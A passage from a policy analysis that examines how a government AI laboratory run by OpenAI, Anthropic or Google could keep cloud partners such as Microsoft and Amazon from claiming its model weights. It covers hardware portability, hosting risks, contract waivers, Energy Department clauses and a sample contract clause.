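Anthropic's practice is good evidence that moving is feasible. Forlini reports that the company has built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs across different clouds, which lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. If a government bought Nvidia or AMD machines, Anthropic would already know how to use them, and it would not need to give up its work on TPUs or Trainium to run the laboratory.

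The evidence that a training run can switch chips partway through is weaker. Software that sends different jobs to different chips does not show that one very large job can move between them without trouble. A laboratory could avoid the problem by starting a new run on its own machines, as it would for Model B. Model A would be harder if the original commercial model depended on kernels written only for TPUs.

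Anthropic also says its software took "years of significant investment to build", so other operators could not quickly match it. The software is background technology that belongs to Anthropic. A separate entity training Model C with its own code would have to build a substitute, or choose one type of chip and depend on its maker.

By using Amazon's Trainium chips as planned, OpenAI will gain experience with them but also write more code that works only on them. If the government chose the laboratory's hardware early, OpenAI could keep versions of its most important programs ready for the government's chips.

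The government could also equip a laboratory with TPUs without putting it in a Google building. Google is only one of the providers of Anthropic's TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which implies that other companies can house the chips. But the laboratory would probably still rely on Google to supply and fix the compiler, the software that turns training code into instructions for the chips.

### When a cloud partner hosts the government's machines

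The government might rent its laboratory's computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since few other companies can supply so much so quickly. It could instead buy the machines and keep them in a cloud company's building, or hire the company's staff to maintain machines on a federal site. All three arrangements would give the cloud company some physical access to the hardware holding the model.

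Storing an operator's model on its machines would not give a cloud company ownership of the model or a broader license to the operator's models. If the company copied Model B's weights for its own products, it would be breaking its hosting contract and probably trade secret law. If the model were classified, the company's employees could also face criminal charges.

But the host would have some power over the laboratory. It could cut off electricity or network connections, deliberately or by accident. It could see how many chips the laboratory used and when, which might reveal that a large training run had begun. It might also put its own computing needs ahead of the laboratory's. Anthropic's prospectus describes this risk for Anthropic.

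Encryption limits what a host can read. The government can encrypt stored weights and keep the key, so that a stolen disk is useless to the thief. But a chip has to work on decrypted numbers, so a host with enough control over a running machine might be able to copy them. Some newer processors also encrypt memory and produce a signed report of the software they are running, but relying on that protection means trusting the chip's maker. If Amazon hosted the laboratory on Trainium, or Google hosted it on TPUs, the government would be trusting the host's own chips to keep the host from reading the weights.

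For an OpenAI laboratory, Microsoft would be the riskiest host. Hosting the laboratory would put Model B's weights on Microsoft's own machines. If Microsoft's license covered the model, only the hosting contract, security law and technical controls would keep the weights from the company's commercial engineers. Amazon would have a weaker legal basis for using a model it hosted, because no published license gives it rights to OpenAI's weights.

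Choosing an existing supplier could help the operator meet its minimum spending commitment. If Anthropic rented the laboratory's machines from Amazon and billed the government, the spending might count toward Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. If the Department of Energy contracted with Amazon directly, the spending probably would not count unless Amazon agreed to credit it. The cheapest arrangement for the operator could therefore leave the government with less direct control over the machines.

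## Contract terms that would keep cloud partners out of the government's models

The government may not have to compel cloud partners, because companies can and often do give up rights by contract. This bears on the fourth premise, about cost, because an agreement reached before the laboratory opened would probably cost far less than an act of Congress. Some of the most useful terms would not need the cloud partner's signature.

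### A waiver signed before the award

In the simplest arrangement, Microsoft would sign a short agreement giving up any rights in models that OpenAI first trained under the operating contract. OpenAI would have to sign too. The government should also be a party, so that it could enforce the waiver itself and the two companies could not cancel it without its consent.

The agreement would also need to release OpenAI from any promise to supply those models. Otherwise, even if Microsoft had no right to the weights, it could still sue OpenAI for withholding them, and OpenAI might turn down the government's contract to avoid that risk.

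A narrow waiver would barely affect Microsoft's business with OpenAI. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI brought in nearly 11 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft would keep that income, its shares in OpenAI, its license to OpenAI's ordinary models, and any rights it has in OpenAI's older code and methods.

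If Anthropic ran the laboratory, Amazon and Google would mostly be confirming that they had no claim. Their signatures would still be useful because the full contracts are secret. If one of them refused to sign or asked for a large payment, officials would have reason to suspect that its contract gave it more rights than the published terms show, although the company might just want money for its signature.

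### What Microsoft received for earlier concessions

Microsoft's rights are negotiable, but the company got a lot in return for its concessions. In October 2025 it let OpenAI serve national security customers on any cloud and gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware, and in April 2026 it gave up exclusivity.

The October concessions were part of a larger bargain. After OpenAI's restructuring, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, according to OpenAI. It also got longer rights to OpenAI's models and the $250 billion Azure commitment. In April, Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI and secured OpenAI's payments through 2030. The companies put no separate price on any concession, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a great deal or nothing for the national security exception.

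Most of these concessions let OpenAI deal with other companies while Microsoft kept its own access, but a waiver would deny Microsoft any access to a model. The best precedent is the hardware exclusion, which removed a whole category of OpenAI's work from Microsoft's license. It is a poor guide to what Microsoft would want in return for a waiver, because OpenAI had not yet sold any hardware.

Microsoft has also helped put an OpenAI model in a government-owned laboratory. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) said the company would work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. By that August, Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), before the October exception for national security customers. But Microsoft gave up little by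 helping, since o3 was a commercial model that its license presumably already covered.

### The price once the government depends on one operator

A cloud partner could ask for much more if the government approached it late. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment it can't easily move and another then raises its price.

Suppose a waiver would cost Microsoft $200 million in lost profits, and the government would pay up to $400 million extra to have OpenAI rather than the next-best developer. Before the government awards the contract, any price between those figures would leave both sides better off, and splitting the difference gives $300 million. Two years later, OpenAI's staff have built the laboratory's systems, and replacing them would cost $3 billion. If the government can't continue without the waiver, splitting the difference now gives $1.6 billion,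 although Microsoft's rights have not changed.

The government would be less exposed if it already owned the new weights and held the only copies. Microsoft could then seek damages from OpenAI while the laboratory kept working. If Congress could take a doubtful claim by paying Microsoft $500 million, Microsoft would also struggle to negotiate a much higher price, unless the government could not wait for legislation.

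The best protection is to settle cloud partners' rights early. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* similarly says that officials buying military systems with replaceable parts need to consider data delivery and licensing "as early as possible". For an AI laboratory, the Energy Department could invite several developers to bid and require each bid to include signed waivers from the developer's cloud partners. If Microsoft then demanded a high price for its waiver, the work might go to Anthropic or Google, and Microsoft would lose something as OpenAI's largest outside investor.

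### An exclusion in the license itself

OpenAI and Microsoft could instead redefine "OpenAI IP" in their license to exclude models made with government money. Only the two companies would have to agree, and they could make the change in their next renegotiation, before any laboratory existed. The exclusion would apply to every later government project.

Microsoft would worry that OpenAI might misuse a broad exclusion. If a small research grant were enough to make a model "government-funded", OpenAI could accept $5 million from an agency and remove a $2 billion model from Microsoft's license. Microsoft would probably insist that the exclusion apply only if the government paid for most of the training and OpenAI did not sell the model. It might also want its rights back if OpenAI later released the model commercially.

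Those limits would suit a secret laboratory but not a project that the government and OpenAI paid for together. The operating contract would also have to bar OpenAI from reversing the exclusion, because OpenAI and Microsoft have already amended their agreement several times. Even if the exclusion worked perfectly, Microsoft would keep its rights in OpenAI's privately funded technology.

### How Energy Department contracts treat earlier promises

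Energy Department contracts already address promises that an operator has made to others, but the closest precedent would help a cloud partner. *Patent rights—management and operating contracts, for-profit contractor, patent waiver* (2024), a standard clause for companies that run the department's laboratories, lets the operator request a free, non-exclusive license to government-owned inventions made there. If the department agrees, the license extends to the operator's American affiliates, and the operator may sublicense the invention "to the extent the Contractor was legally obligated to do so" when the department awarded the contract.

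This wording could let OpenAI sublicense government-owned inventions to Microsoft if it had promised Microsoft a license to its future inventions before signing an operating contract. The clause covers only patents, so it would not give Microsoft a model's weights. The department can refuse to license the operator. To keep exclusive control of an AI laboratory's inventions, it would have to do so or remove the right to sublicense.

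Other standard terms make the operator disclose or clear outside claims:

- When reporting an invention, the operator must identify any agreement relating to it.
- Under *Rights in data-facilities*, an operator that knowingly puts someone else's copyrighted material into data or software it delivers must first get the government a free license. If it can't, it needs written permission to include the material.
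- If a subcontractor refuses to give the government the required rights in data, the operator must report the refusal and may not go ahead without written approval.

Under the subcontractor rule, if OpenAI hired Microsoft to help design or operate the laboratory's machines, Microsoft would normally have to accept the government's data terms for that work. But accepting them would not necessarily cancel Microsoft's earlier license from OpenAI.

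Cooperative research agreements between national laboratories and companies can record what each side owned at the start. The Department of Energy's *Multi-Laboratory Multi-Participant HydroGEN CRADA* (2024), a template for hydrogen research, has each party list its background intellectual property in an annex. The other parties may use that property only for the agreed work and get no license to commercialize it.

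The template would need changes for AI. Its definition of intellectual property leaves out trade secrets, which it handles separately as proprietary information, and it holds no party liable for failing to list something. For OpenAI, the most important items to list might be unpublished training methods and the agreements that promise them to Microsoft. A government laboratory would need a list that covered both, with a penalty for omissions.

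None of these terms requires an operator's existing licensee to sign a waiver before the award. Such a government requirement would be new, although disclosure and clearance are already routine.

### A separate company that gives nothing back

The Energy Department often requires the winning bidder to create a company solely to run the laboratory. Triad National Security, LLC, for instance, manages Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Acquisition Regulations; Performance Guarantees* (1998), which proposed formal rules for guaranteeing such companies' performance, the department listed six reasons for using them, including isolating the operator from its parent for security and limiting the flow of information between the two.

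Current rules also require limits on dealings between an operator and its parent. According to the Department of Energy's *Contractor Qualifications*, these limits must address access to the facility, "technical transfer of information" and other advantages that the parent might gain from the contract. The rules leave the details to the contracting officer, who could bar an OpenAI subsidiary from passing any model or method back to OpenAI.

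Microsoft would not have to agree to any of this, but if its license covered models owned by OpenAI's affiliates, it might still accuse OpenAI of breaking its promise. The subsidiary's refusal to share the models would therefore protect the government more than it would protect OpenAI.

A guarantee from the parent company could make this conflict worse. Companies created for a single contract have few assets, so the Department of Energy's *Requirement for Guarantee of Performance* (2000) makes a satisfactory guarantee a condition of the award. The parent must then take on all the subsidiary's obligations under the operating contract. OpenAI could have to guarantee to the government that Microsoft would get nothing, even though its older contract with Microsoft required the opposite.

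An independent nonprofit would be less likely to count as an affiliate, but it would have no wealthy parent to guarantee its work. The government would have to find another guarantor or confirm that the nonprofit had enough resources. The nonprofit would also need its own license to OpenAI's technology, unless it built everything itself.

### New weights and a license to older methods

Training a model from scratch would remove any claim based on the company's old weights. The government and the operator could agree to this without a cloud partner, but it would be expensive. If a full training run cost $2 billion and tuning an existing model cost $50 million, the government would pay an extra $1.95 billion, partly for a clearer claim to the result. It might have to pay again for each generation.

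A license to everything OpenAI develops, whoever owns it, would also cover new weights, so the government would still want a waiver. Microsoft would also keep its rights to the older code and methods used to build the new model.

The government would need rights in that older technology too. OpenAI can grant them without Microsoft's consent now that Microsoft's license is non-exclusive. The facilities license in the Department of Energy patent clause is a useful starting point. It gives the government irrevocable rights to use inventions used in operating the facility, including those the operator made or acquired before the contract. If the government transfers the facility, it can transfer the license too.

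However, the license applies only at that facility. It is also a poor fit for secret methods, because the clause defines an invention as something that patent law might protect. An AI laboratory would need a broader license that covers code and unpatented methods and permits training later models at other government sites and under other operators. OpenAI would charge more for that license, because a later operator might be Anthropic, whose engineers would then see OpenAI's training code.

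The government would also need its own copy of the code, because OpenAI could cut off access to a company repository during a dispute.

### Keeping laboratory methods out of commercial models

A ban on taking training methods back to the company would close the least visible route by which they could reach a cloud partner. The ban would need the operator's agreement but not Microsoft's. The department's standard data clause already denies operators private use of uranium enrichment data, and the department could write a similar exception for AI training methods.

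The Department of Energy's patent clause lists fields in which the operator cannot keep title to inventions without a specific waiver, including uranium enrichment and classified national security technology. The department reserves the right to add fields "unilaterally", so it could add AI training. Owning the patents would not stop an engineer from using an unpatented idea, however.

A one-way flow of code would be the easiest part of the ban to check. OpenAI could bring its latest training code into the laboratory each month, but nothing would go back without written permission. Investigators could then compare OpenAI's files with the laboratory's. This would also make it easier to tell which improvements the government had paid for.

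The rule would be harder to apply to what people remember. The government could require OpenAI to keep staff who return from the laboratory off similar commercial work for a year, long enough for many lessons to go out of date. That would make the laboratory a less attractive place to work, and OpenAI would want payment for going without its researchers. The restriction also would not stop staff from leaving for another developer.

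The government might not need a complete ban. Officials could, for example, let the company use methods for preventing accidents but withhold methods that made models better at breaking into networks. Each permission would let a cloud partner benefit indirectly, but officials would have chosen to allow it.

### Waiting until 2033

The government could also wait for Microsoft's license to end after 2032, which would require no consent or payment. A laboratory that opened in 2028 would spend its first five years under that license, so delaying the opening until the license ended would mean giving up five years of work.

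Delaying delivery might be enough instead. If the laboratory classified its models from the start, Microsoft could not receive them before its license ended. Microsoft might still be able to demand models made before 2033, depending on unpublished terms about which rights survive the license. OpenAI would also have to promise not to renew the license for the government's models, since the companies have already extended Microsoft's rights once. Delay would not address Amazon's license to use Claude in its own services, because that license has no published end date.

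### Signing up the cloud partner, or choosing Google

If Microsoft were a party to the operating contract, the government could enforce Microsoft's promises directly. The Department of Energy's cooperative research template shows that several laboratories and companies can sign a single agreement with shared rules on older technology. Its other terms would be a poor basis for exclusive government control, because they give each company the option of an exclusive license to the laboratories' inventions in an agreed field.

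Full membership could also give Microsoft too much influence. If every amendment needed its signature, Microsoft could delay changes that had nothing to do with its license. A separate agreement among Microsoft, OpenAI and the government would avoid this. Microsoft could promise to stay out of the models in return for payment, and it would have no say in running the laboratory.

Google, by contrast, owns both its Gemini models and its cloud. If Google ran the laboratory, the government would not need a waiver from a separate cloud partner, because Google could speak for both its AI researchers and its cloud business. The government would still have to ask whether Google had promised its future models to anyone else.

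If Google operated the laboratory, its own cloud business would want the government's models for the same reasons Microsoft would, and its engineers could more easily learn about them from colleagues. The government would have to restrict the operator's usual right to private use, refuse any patent license that extended to affiliates, and separate the laboratory from the rest of Google.

Choosing Google would also leave the government dependent on one company for the models, the staff and possibly the chips. It would solve the outside license problem but make the operator stronger.

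### A sample clause

The following clause combines the most useful terms. It is illustrative, and a real contract would need longer definitions:

1. A "government model" is any set of weights that the operator first trains or changes under this contract, including an adapter, and any later version made from those weights. The government owns everything the operator adds.
2. The operator and its affiliates will not use a government model for themselves or give anyone else a copy, access or a license without the government's written permission.
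3. The cloud partner gives up any present or future right to a government model. It will not seek damages from the operator or its affiliates for withholding one.
4. Everyone keeps their existing rights in technology made outside this contract. The operator licenses the technology used in the work to the government, which may use it to run, repair and replace government models at any site and with any operator. The operator will deliver a complete copy.
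5. The operator will not use government models, their outputs or methods first developed under this contract to improve any other model without written permission.
6. Before the award, the operator will list every agreement that might give someone else rights in its future models. The contract takes effect only when every cloud partner on that list has signed.
7. These promises continue after the contract ends or the government declassifies a model.

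If OpenAI were the operator and Microsoft the cloud partner, the clause would have different effects on Model A, the tuned commercial model, and Model B, the model trained from scratch:

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What would the government own? | The tuning, but not the original weights | All the weights |
| What could Microsoft still use? | The original model and the tools for tuning it | OpenAI's older methods, as far as its license covers them |
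| Could Microsoft build something similar? | Fairly easily, if it had similar data | Only with a large training run of its own |
| What if Microsoft refused to sign but the government went ahead? | It might claim the tuned version or damages from OpenAI | It might claim damages from OpenAI but would struggle to get the weights |

With Model A, even a better-drafted contract would give the government exclusive control only of the difference its data made to the model. If OpenAI tuned a commercial model on secret records of attacks on federal networks, Microsoft could still tune the original model on attacks against its own customers.

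The clause protects Model B much more, because Microsoft would have no similar weights to start from. The clause's weak point would be its ban on reusing methods, because the government would find it very hard to prove a breach that relied only on a researcher's memory.
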